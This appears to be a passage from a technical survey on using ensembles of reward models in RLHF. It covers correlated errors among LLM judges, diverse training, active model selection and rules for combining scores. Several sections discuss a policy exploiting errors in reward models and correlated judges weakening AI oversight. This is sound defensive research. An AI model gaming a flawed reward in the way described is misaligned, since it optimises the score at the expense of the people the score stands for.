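A model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.58 if it is confident and right in 60% of cases and confident and wrong in 5%. If the confident mistakes double to 10%, the score falls to 0.44.

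The researchers trained the models on three collections of comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The Bayesian head performed best in most settings but lost to the 20 heads on one of the three collections. Larger base models brought diminishing returns because confident mistakes declined more slowly than confident correct predictions increased.

The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the base model frozen did much better with a Skywork reward model, already trained on about 26 million comparisons, than with a general-purpose Qwen model. With the Qwen model, LoRA adapters and dropout did better than the frozen-base methods because they also adjust the rest of the network. They need more compute, though, and the researchers ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

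Starting every member from one strong reward model improves accuracy, but all the members then inherit that model's mistakes, so disagreement among them is less likely to expose those mistakes. *RewardUQ* doesn't measure this effect, and it tests on benchmark answers, not answers from a policy that has trained against the scores. The rate of confident mistakes also depends on how wide the ranges are. *RewardUQ* uses two standard deviations on either side for the heads and for dropout, but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head.

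### Shared errors across model families

Combining reward models from different suppliers brings in varied pretraining without training any new models. The models may still share errors, and most of the evidence on this comes from general-purpose language models that answer questions or act as judges.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the second leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate on the second leaderboard, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when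 both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. These figures don't prove that the models share a flaw in their training, because some wrong options are tempting, but shared errors hurt a majority vote whatever their cause.

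Accurate models agree often just because they are both usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure that, for two-way choices without probabilities, reduces to

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. If they agree on 91%, the measure is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also takes account of the models' probabilities and of which wrong option they choose.

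Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain the trend. If the trend continues, models' judgments will become less independent as the models improve, while people will find it harder to spot the models' mistakes themselves.

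Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows that a model's supplier is a poor guide to whether its errors are independent. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced this to 1.93. On pairs of answers from RewardBench, a task closer to reward modelling, the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

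The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. When they disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, so disagreement was a useful warning. Kohli also estimated that ten human labels per item carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that another person's judgement adds more new information than another model's.

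Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the measurement with newer models. They asked judges to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
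| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from three companies, yet together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding the small models doubled the six-model panel's effective number of independent judges and raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, because weak and strong models rarely made the same mistakes. But the larger panel was less accurate than the three strongest judges. A panel can reach a high effective number by including poor judges with unusual errors, so a developer who selects reward models for diversity alone could end up with a worse ensemble.

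Varying the training seed also added little here. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their seed, and the judges' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11.

Reward models may share more errors than prompted judges do, since many of them learn from the same public comparisons. In a small test by Afrin and Shihab, four learned evaluators had an effective number of about 1.5. Ensembles can still help when errors overlap this much. On school mathematics problems with checkable answers, averaging five evaluators selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single evaluator did, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8 points. The policy in that test solved only 3% of the problems, so the gain may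 differ for stronger policies.

### Training members to differ

A developer can also make diversity part of the training objective. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method called DivDis for data that several rules fit equally well. For example, if every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier could label them all correctly by recognizing either the animal or the background. Ordinary ensembles seldom contain both kinds of classifier, because separately trained networks tend to learn the same simple rule.

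DivDis uses several heads on a shared network, which all learn from the labelled data. It also needs unlabelled examples from the setting where the developer will use the classifier, such as photographs that include cows in the desert. The heads train to minimize

The heads are trained together to minimise the sum of three terms: their total error on labelled data, λ₁ times the total mutual information between pairs of heads on unlabelled data, and λ₂ times a penalty on lopsided predictions.

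Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's prediction reduces uncertainty about another's. Lee and colleagues chose it because, if disagreement were rewarded directly, a head could disagree on every item by always giving the opposite of another head's answer, while using exactly the same feature of the input. If two heads each pick each of two classes half the time, their mutual information is one bit whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero when their predictions are independent, which means they differ on half the items. The last term of the objective stops a head from achieving independence by putting every item in one class.

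The developer then finds the unlabelled items on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label a few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training data, all the waterbirds appeared over water and all the landbirds over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary two-member ensemble scored 34.8%, while DivDis scored 82.4% using 16 labels to choose between two heads. Using labels to choose between the ordinary ensemble's members raised its score only to 36.0%. The labels helped only when one of the members had learned the right rule.

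Forced disagreement was informative in that test because the unlabelled photographs contained birds over the "wrong" background. The method can't separate two features that always occur together, and it produces no diversity if only one rule fits the labelled data. It was less successful on photographs of faces, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1%, but its developers had used extra labels to tune it.

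Lee and colleagues worked with image and text classifiers, and applying their method to reward models would raise a further problem. Suppose the two rules are "prefer the better answer" and "prefer the longer answer". If better answers tend to be longer in the unlabelled pairs, the two correct predictors are not independent, and the objective pushes at least one head away from its rule. A developer would need pairs in which the longer answer is worse, and answers from a policy that has begun to overoptimize are a natural source.

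The amount of disagreement also loses its usual meaning, because it depends on the developer's choice of λ₁ as well as on gaps in the data. If the developer in the opening example had trained the five reward models this way, the fifth model's low score for A would show that a scoring rule consistent with the comparisons ranks B higher, but not how likely A is to be bad. It would also show that a human label on this pair would help decide between the rules.

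## Choosing a single reward model

The simplest way to deal with disagreement is to use only one reward model. Developers usually choose the one that is right most often on held-out comparisons. But test sets are often too small to show which of the leading candidates is best, and the most accurate reward model doesn't always give the best results in use.

### How much a test set can show

Suppose a reward model is right 70% of the time, and a developer measures its accuracy on 1,000 comparisons. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so another 1,000 comparisons of the same kind could easily give 68% or 72%. Halving the standard error takes 4,000 comparisons.

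Picking the top scorer biases its score upward, because a candidate can come first partly through luck on the test set. If 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be about 72.7% on average. Testing the candidates on the same comparisons correlates their errors, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest score is 71.9% on average. To get an unbiased figure, the developer has to retest the winner on comparisons that weren't used to choose it.

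### Only disputed comparisons can rank two candidates

When two candidate reward models are tested on the same comparisons, most of the labels don't help to rank them. If both models score the same answer higher, they are both right or both wrong, so the label doesn't change the difference between their totals. Only the labels for comparisons where the models disagree help to rank them, because exactly one model is right on each.

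Suppose reward models P and Q disagree on 100 of 1,000 comparisons, and the human labels match P on 60 of those and Q on 40. P's accuracy is then (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points, higher than Q's. Labelling all 1,000 comparisons would give the same difference but require ten times as many labels. The standard error of the difference is about √100 / 1,000, or 1 point, so P's lead is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the developer had tested P and Q on separate sets of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error would have been about 2 points.

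This reasoning holds even if some labels are wrong, but mistakes make the better model harder to identify. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, P's expected lead shrinks from 20 comparisons to 10 while the standard error stays about the same. The developer then needs about four times as many disputed comparisons to be equally sure.

The 100 labels rank P above Q, but they don't show whether P is good. If both models are right on 650 of the 900 undisputed comparisons, P's accuracy is 71% and Q's is 69%. If both are right on only 300, the figures are 36% and 34%. The disputed comparisons look the same in either case. Afrin and Shihab proved that no calculation on the scores can reveal this shared error.

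The developer therefore also needs labels on some undisputed comparisons, but a random sample is enough. Labelling 100 of the 900 would measure P's accuracy with a standard error of about 4 points. The 200 labels in total would give the exact difference in accuracy between the models on this test set and a rough estimate of each model's accuracy.

### Active model selection

With more than two candidates, some disagreements are more useful to label than others. Labeling a disagreement between two models that are already far behind does little to identify the best one. Active model selection is a family of methods for choosing which items to label to find the best of several trained models. The labels are used only to rank the models, not to retrain them.

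Karimi, Gürel and colleagues (2020), in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, propose a method called Model Picker for items that arrive one at a time. It works as follows:

1. Give each model a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is its estimated number of mistakes so far. The constant η is √(log k / 2t) for k models at the t-th item, so it shrinks over time.
2. For each possible label, add up the weights of the models that would be wrong, as a share W of the total. Find the largest value of W(1 − W).
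3. Request a label with that probability, or with probability η if that is higher. If all the models agree, don't request one.
4. If the label arrives, add 1/q to L for every model that was wrong, where q was the probability of requesting it.

The last step corrects for items that nobody labelled. For example, a mistake that had a one-in-ten chance of being found counts as ten mistakes.

With five equally weighted reward models, the product of the two sides' weights is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a four-to-one split and 0.24 for a three-to-two split. If the fifth model does badly and its weight falls to 2%, the product is only about 0.02 when it alone disagrees. Model Picker then requests few labels for those cases, which makes it efficient at finding the best model but poor at finding that model's mistakes.

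Karimi and colleagues proved that, if the items are independent draws from one source, the probability of naming the wrong model after T items is at most

k · exp(−0.18 λ √(T log k)).

Here T counts only items on which at least two models disagree. The constant λ measures how easy the choice is. For each other model, the ratio is the square of the best model's lead in accuracy divided by the share of items on which exactly one of the two is right, and λ is the smallest of these ratios. A two-point lead is therefore easier to confirm when two reward models seldom disagree. With that lead, the better model is right on three-quarters of the disputed comparisons if the two disagree on 4% of all comparisons, but on only 52.5% of them if the two disagree on 40%.

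The formula shows what makes a choice hard, but it greatly overestimates how many comparisons are needed. For P and Q, bringing the bound down to 5% would take about 380,000 disputed comparisons. But if P is right in 60% of disputes, choosing the model that is right more often in a sample of about 65 disputes picks P 95% of the time.

In experiments, Model Picker did much better than its guarantee. It needed labels for 13% of the items to find the best of 102 image classifiers with 90% confidence. The best competing method needed 2.5 times as many labels on two image datasets, 1.7 times as many on gas-sensor readings and 1.2 times as many on emotions in text. The researchers had adapted most of the competing methods from methods for training models, so they were not strong baselines.

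### Starting from the consensus

Model Picker starts with no estimate of which model is best. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, which needs fewer labels because it starts from the models' predictions. CODA needs the whole pool of unlabelled items in advance. It describes each classifier with a table showing how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, an idea statisticians first used to combine doctors' judgements.

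CODA adds up all the models' predictions to get a provisional label for every item, then fills in each model's table by comparing that model's predictions with those labels. It uses the tables to calculate the probability that each model is the best. For every unlabelled item, it then calculates how much a label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. A person labels the most informative item, CODA updates the tables, and the cycle repeats.

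Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks. CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half the cases, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. To compare methods, they added up how far each method's chosen model fell short of the best one after each of the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest total on 18 tasks.

CODA did worse than labelling at random on four tasks. In the two worst cases, its total was 6.1 and 2.3 times that of random labelling. In both, one class was much more common than the other, and some models strongly favoured one class. On the worst task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, CODA ended up choosing a model that gave the same answer every time.

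Neither Karimi and colleagues nor Kay and colleagues tested their method on reward models. The basic idea should carry over, because a reward model that compares two answers is a classifier with two classes. But CODA might lose much of its advantage. If the order of the answers is random, "the first is better" and "the second is better" are interchangeable, so a model's table contains little more than its overall accuracy. The starting consensus is a greater concern. If four reward models all overrate confident answers, the provisional labels will favour those answers too, and a fifth model that avoids the mistake will start with a low rating. Labels can correct this, but only once they outweigh the prior.

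*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest extension to language models. Its candidates write answers instead of scoring them. The method selects prompts on which the models most likely to be the best give dissimilar answers, then compares those answers with a reference answer. On 23 datasets, it needed up to 81.8% fewer reference answers than the strongest alternative to find the best model. It doesn't cover reward models either. All three methods look for the model with the highest average score on a fixed set of items, which may be the wrong target for a reward model.

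### Accuracy and the results of training

A reward model's accuracy is only useful if it leads to better answers. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-16 results well but poorly predicted which of the decent reward models would work better in reinforcement learning. In those training runs, the policy started with an average score of 54.1 over nine tasks. Decent reward models raised it to about the level of a policy trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which scored 60.3. DPO trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

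Training the policy on different prompts from the reward model's could also worsen the result. Reward models trained only on the Skywork comparisons did badly when the policy trained on prompts from the Tulu project. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and data, rather than download the model. The original RewardBench was a worse guide than the later benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

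Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart. They measure this by the reward variance for a prompt x,

V = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are two answers sampled from the policy. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, V is small and the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), with V averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum.

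They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, treating a strong reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained five weaker reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's answers correctly. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate but had the lowest variance. All the scores were on a common scale. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first two passes through the prompts, one of the weaker models worked better than the true scores.

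After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, so it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because true quality levels off sooner under an inaccurate model and may then fall.

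Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best choice differed from one policy to another. The least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own score, but without a corresponding rise in true quality. Developers can measure variance without human labels by sampling answers from their policy and scoring them with the reward model. Variance is worth checking when a reward model is already accurate, but high variance is not a good reason to choose an inaccurate one.

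### Accuracy and the choice of an answer

In best-of-n selection, the distance between scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model would always make the best choice. Actual reward models are far from perfect, and their overall accuracy can hide how poorly they separate similar answers. Landesberg's main judge achieved only 21% of the possible gain. Landesberg also compared five language-model judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

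| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation ranked the five judges in the right order, so a developer could have used it to pick the best one, but it was a misleading measure of how good that judge was. It also depends on which answers are in the test set. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers.

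Answers from a single policy may be even harder to judge. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers per prompt from the same model, a judge had an overall correlation of 0.70 but captured only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot is too small for a reliable estimate, but its setup is the closest to how developers use best-of-n selection.

Some of the loss came from ties. The main judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21%. Reward models with continuous scores rarely tie, so ties are mostly a problem for prompted judges. The rest of the problem applies to both reward models and prompted judges, and a developer can test for it by labelling several answers to each prompt and checking how often the candidate model or judge picks the best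 one.

### A different reward model for each prompt

A developer can use different reward models for different tasks, since one may be better at mathematics and another at creative writing. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player must divide a limited number of pulls between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each reward model corresponds to one of the machines.

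LASeR chooses one reward model for each batch of prompts. It represents the batch by a list of numbers, c, taken from the policy's internal representation of the prompts, and picks the model k with the highest value of

c·θₖ + α√(c·Aₖ⁻¹c).

The first term predicts how useful model k will be for prompts like these. The second is a bonus for models that LASeR has rarely tried on such prompts, and α sets its size. The chosen model scores 30 answers per prompt, and LASeR uses the scores to pair better answers with worse ones and trains the policy on the pairs. It then uses the training loss to update θₖ and Aₖ, treating a lower loss as a sign that the chosen model was more useful.

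Nguyen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four reward models and measured its average accuracy on three reasoning tests.

| How the reward models were used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model throughout, average over the four | 73.6% |
| The model with the best RewardBench score | 74.9% |
| A random model for each batch | 74.7% |
| Average of the four scores | 73.7% |
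| Pairs on which the models agreed most | 75.4% |
| LASeR | 76.3% |

Choosing a reward model at random for each batch worked about as well as always using the model ranked highest on the benchmark, and better than always using a typical one. Variety accounts for part of LASeR's advantage, and learning which model to use adds another 1.6 points. LASeR also took about half as long to train as averaging the scores, because it runs only one reward model at a time. On open-ended requests, a language-model judge preferred answers from the policy trained with LASeR to those from the policy trained with the benchmark's top model 56% of the time.

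The comparison with averaging may overstate LASeR's advantage, because the four models' raw scores can differ in scale. The method that relied on agreement about rankings did better than the plain average. A more serious weakness is that the feedback includes no human judgement. A low training loss means that the reward model's preferences were easy for the policy to learn. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign of clear and consistent rankings, but a reward model that always prefers the longer answer also ranks clearly and consistently. The reasoning tests suggest that the signal worked on problems with known answers, but they don't show that it would steer the policy away from a reward model with a simple, wrong rule.

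Later work uses human labels before training starts. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes BayesianRouter, which learns from existing preference data which reward model is most reliable for each kind of comparison. During training, it uses Thompson sampling to choose a model for each new pair of answers. It samples a reliability value for every model from its current probability distribution, uses the model with the highest value, and updates the distribution based on the policy's progress. The preference data give it a better starting point than guessing, though they may be a poor guide to the unusual answers that appear late in training.

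### What a single model saves and what it loses

The strongest argument for using a single reward model is that it takes less compute. Choosing the best of 16 answers takes 16 scorings with one model and 80 with five. Eisenstein and colleagues' results also suggest that a developer with enough compute for five models may do about as well with one larger model. With a single model, the developer also doesn't have to put different models' scores on a common scale or justify a rule for combining them.

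A single model is also easier to audit. When reviewers find a bad answer with a high score, they know which model produced the score and which comparisons it learned from, and they can retest that model after a fix. With a method like LASeR, they first need a record of which reward model scored that batch.

The disadvantage of choosing a single reward model is that the developer can't see when the other candidates disagree with it. In the example with five reward models, a developer who chose any of the first four would select answer A without learning that the fifth scored it 2.4 points below B. A developer who chose the fifth would select B without learning that four equally accurate models favored A, and the records would make both decisions look equally certain.

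Keeping the rejected candidates as checkers avoids much of this loss. If one model selects from 16 answers and the other four score only its top two, the total is 24 scorings instead of 80. During policy training, the developer could run the same check on a small sample of answers. More frequent disagreements would be a reason to look more closely, since equally accurate reward models tend to diverge as optimization continues. The second most accurate candidate is not necessarily the best checker, because a somewhat weaker model with different training data may catch mistakes that the two most accurate models share.

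## Averaging scores and penalizing disagreement

A developer who keeps all the candidate reward models can merge their scores into one number and use it like the score of a single model. The simplest way is to average them. In the example with five reward models, answer A averages 1.2 and answer B averages 0.7, so the ensemble selects A.

### What averaging guarantees

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much averaging helps. Suppose an answer's true quality is q, reward model j gives it the score rⱼ, and the average score is r̄. Then

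(r̄ − q)² = average of (rⱼ − q)² − average of (rⱼ − r̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their spread. This follows from writing rⱼ − q as (rⱼ − r̄) + (r̄ − q), squaring it, and averaging over the models. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Researchers call this result the ambiguity decomposition because Krogh and Vedelsby called the spread "ambiguity".

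The spread can't be negative, so the squared error of the average score is never larger than the average squared error of the members. This holds for each individual answer, whether or not the members' errors are independent. Here is the calculation for answer A under two assumptions about its true quality.

| | True quality 2.0 | True quality −1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the five models | 3.06 | 12.03 |
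| Spread of their scores | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Squared error of the average score | 0.64 | 9.61 |
| Squared error of the best model | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the average does better than a model picked at random but worse than the best model. If A's true quality is 2.0, the average does worse than four of the five models because the fifth drags it down. Averaging therefore suits a developer who doesn't know which model is best, but it's less attractive when the developer has good evidence that a particular model is better.

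The spread is 2.42 in both columns, although the average score's squared error is 15 times larger in the second. Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that the models' average squared error is always at least as large as the spread. Large disagreement therefore means that some of the models are wrong, but they can also be wrong when they disagree very little.

The decomposition also holds for unequal weights, as long as they are not negative and add up to one. The best weight for a member can be zero if the member is too inaccurate or too similar to the others. To find good weights, a developer needs labels to estimate each member's error but can use unlabelled answers to estimate how the members' scores vary together. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a study of AI forecasting teams, measures a model's contribution by how much worse the best team becomes without it. A model can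 do well on this measure by disagreeing usefully with its teammates, even if others are more accurate.

The result covers only squared error and the arithmetic mean. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They proved matching results for other measures of error, each with its own way of combining predictions. For the log loss that developers use to train reward models, the right combination is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the same as averaging the score differences. The five models' leads for A average 0.5 points, which gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. The ensemble's loss is then 0.23 lower than the members' average loss, whichever answer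 the person chooses.

But this guarantee does not cover the number of correct choices. Wood and colleagues show that the effect of diversity on that number depends on the labels. If B is the better answer in the example, the average selects the wrong answer every time, while a reward model picked at random would select B one time in five. When most members are wrong, averaging overrides the minority that is right. Best-of-n selection is a choice of this kind, so a more accurate average score can still lead to a worse pick.

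### Medians and merged models

The median picks A by a wider margin, 1.9 to 0.7, because it doesn't depend on how far the fifth score lies from the others. If the fifth model scored A at −19, the median would stay at 1.9, but the mean would fall to −2.2 and the ensemble would select B. The median therefore protects against one badly broken reward model, but it also discounts a single very low score that is correct. A's median becomes low only if at least three of the five models give it a low score.

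The ambiguity decomposition doesn't apply to the median, which also needs scores with the offsets removed.

Another option is to average the reward models themselves. The developer takes each parameter in the network, averages its value over all the models, and ends up with one model that costs no more to run than any of the originals. Ramé and colleagues proposed this for reward models in 2024 under the name WARM, for weight averaged reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the rule as

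φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_J) / J,

where φⱼ stands for all the parameters of model j. If a score were a linear function of the parameters, averaging the parameters would be the same as averaging the scores. Neural networks aren't linear, so the two give similar results only when the models' parameters are close together. It makes no sense at all to average models with different architectures, which rules out the most varied ensembles.

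A merged model has the same drawback for oversight as a single chosen one, because nobody can see from its score that the fifth model would have rejected A.

### Two ways to penalize disagreement

Coste and colleagues compared the mean with two pessimistic scores. One is the lowest score that any member gives, which they call worst-case optimization. The other, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

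r̄ − λ · average of (rⱼ − r̄)².

Larger values of λ penalize disagreement more. These are the results of all four rules for the five-model example, with λ = 0.5.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 0.7 | A |
| Median | 1.9 | 0.7 | A |
| Minimum | −1.9 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean minus λ times the variance | −0.01 | 0.69 | B |

If at least one model doesn't overrate an answer, the minimum score doesn't overrate it either, so a policy can't gain by exploiting errors in only some of the models. Taking the minimum also requires no tuning. But each added model can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, and a single model that wrongly gives a good answer a low score can cause it to be rejected.

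The variance penalty uses all the scores, but λ depends on their scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so the developer must halve λ to keep the same ranking. Here, A wins when λ is below 0.21 and B wins when it is above.

The penalty can also make an answer's combined score fall when one model's score for it rises. Suppose all five models score an answer at 1, and then the fifth model's score rises to 6. The mean rises from 1 to 2, but the variance rises from 0 to 4, so with λ = 0.5 the penalized score drops from 1 to 0. This drop is useful if the policy is exploiting an error in the fifth model, but harmful if the answer is unusually good and only the fifth model scores it correctly.

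In the original example, the fifth model's low score for A is either a valid warning or a mistake, and each rule carries an implicit assumption about which it is. Suppose that either the fifth model's scores or the average scores of the other four are right. A is then 1.2 points better than B if the four are right, and 2.4 points worse if the fifth is. Choosing A gives a better result on average as long as the chance that the fifth model is right is below 34%. The mean gives the fifth model a weight of 20%, the same as every other model. Using the minimum amounts to treating the fifth model's score for A as certainly correct. The real probability could be estimated from a record of how often the fifth model was right in past disputes, but not from the ten scores alone.

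### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

Here r is the uncertain score of an answer, E is the average over its possible scores, and β is a positive constant. With an ensemble, E is the average over the members' scores.

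The derivation treats pessimism as a game. Let p be the distribution of scores that the ensemble gives an answer. An imaginary adversary wants the answer to look bad and may replace p with any other distribution Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

1. The adversary minimizes E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).
2. The best choice for Q multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and divides by a constant, Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)], so that the probabilities add up to one. Low scores gain weight.
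3. For this Q, the KL divergence is −E_Q[r]/β − log Z. Multiplying by β and adding E_Q[r] cancels the average score and leaves −β log Z, which is the formula.

When β is very large, the adversary can barely change the distribution, and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. In between, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance penalty is an approximation that leaves out skewness and higher-order terms.

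The five-model example shows both the range of the formula and the limits of the approximation.

| β | Weight on the fifth model for A | Exact score of A | Variance penalty's score of A | Exact score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 92% | −0.37 | −0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | −1.74 | −10.9 | 0.62 |

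A loses its lead at a β of just under 3. At a β of 1, the variance penalty is too lenient, because four similar high scores and one very low one are far from normally distributed. At a β of 0.1, the variance penalty gives A −10.9, although no model scored A below −1.9. Hahami and colleagues note that nothing in the ensemble can justify a score below the lowest member's. The exact formula never gives a score below that minimum, and unlike the variance penalty, its result never falls when one model's score rises.

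They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and a handful of models gives too few scores to estimate much more than the distribution's mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of √(2/(J − 1)) for J normally distributed scores, which is 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 models. A penalty calculated from five scores is therefore a rough estimate for any one answer, though the errors may average out over a training run.

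The derivation is less helpful for setting λ, the strength of the penalty. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty in policy training, which makes λ equal to 1/(2β) and removes the need to tune it. They add that the two constants don't have to match. In practice, the constants probably should differ. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01, which would imply a λ of 50, but they got good results with values of 0.1 and 0.5. In the five-model example, a λ of 50 would give A a score of about −120.

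Hahami and colleagues show that a different starting point, ordinary Bayesian averaging over uncertainty about the score, leads to the same formula with both minus signs removed, so disagreement raises an answer's score. With β = 1, A gets 1.77 instead of −0.37. The mathematics therefore doesn't require pessimism. A developer who chooses it to guard against exploited errors has to justify it by the harm those errors would do.

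### The link to offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning used pessimistic scores before developers applied them to reward models. An offline learner has to find a good policy from a fixed record of past actions and their results, such as a hospital's treatment records, without trying anything new. It estimates the value of each action and looks for the highest estimate. The estimates are least reliable for actions that are rare in the record, so the learner tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. Conservative Q-learning, a well-known 2020 method, counters this by lowering the estimated value of actions outside the record.

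The standard argument for pessimism is short. Let L(y) be a pessimistic score that never exceeds the true quality q(y), and select the answer ŷ with the highest pessimistic score. Then for every other answer y,

q(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y).

Let y be the best answer available. The loss from choosing ŷ instead is at most q(y) − L(y), the amount by which the rule underrates y. Mistakes in scoring bad answers no longer matter, however many bad answers the policy could produce. Without the pessimism, the rule could pick a bad answer over y just because it badly overrated that one answer.

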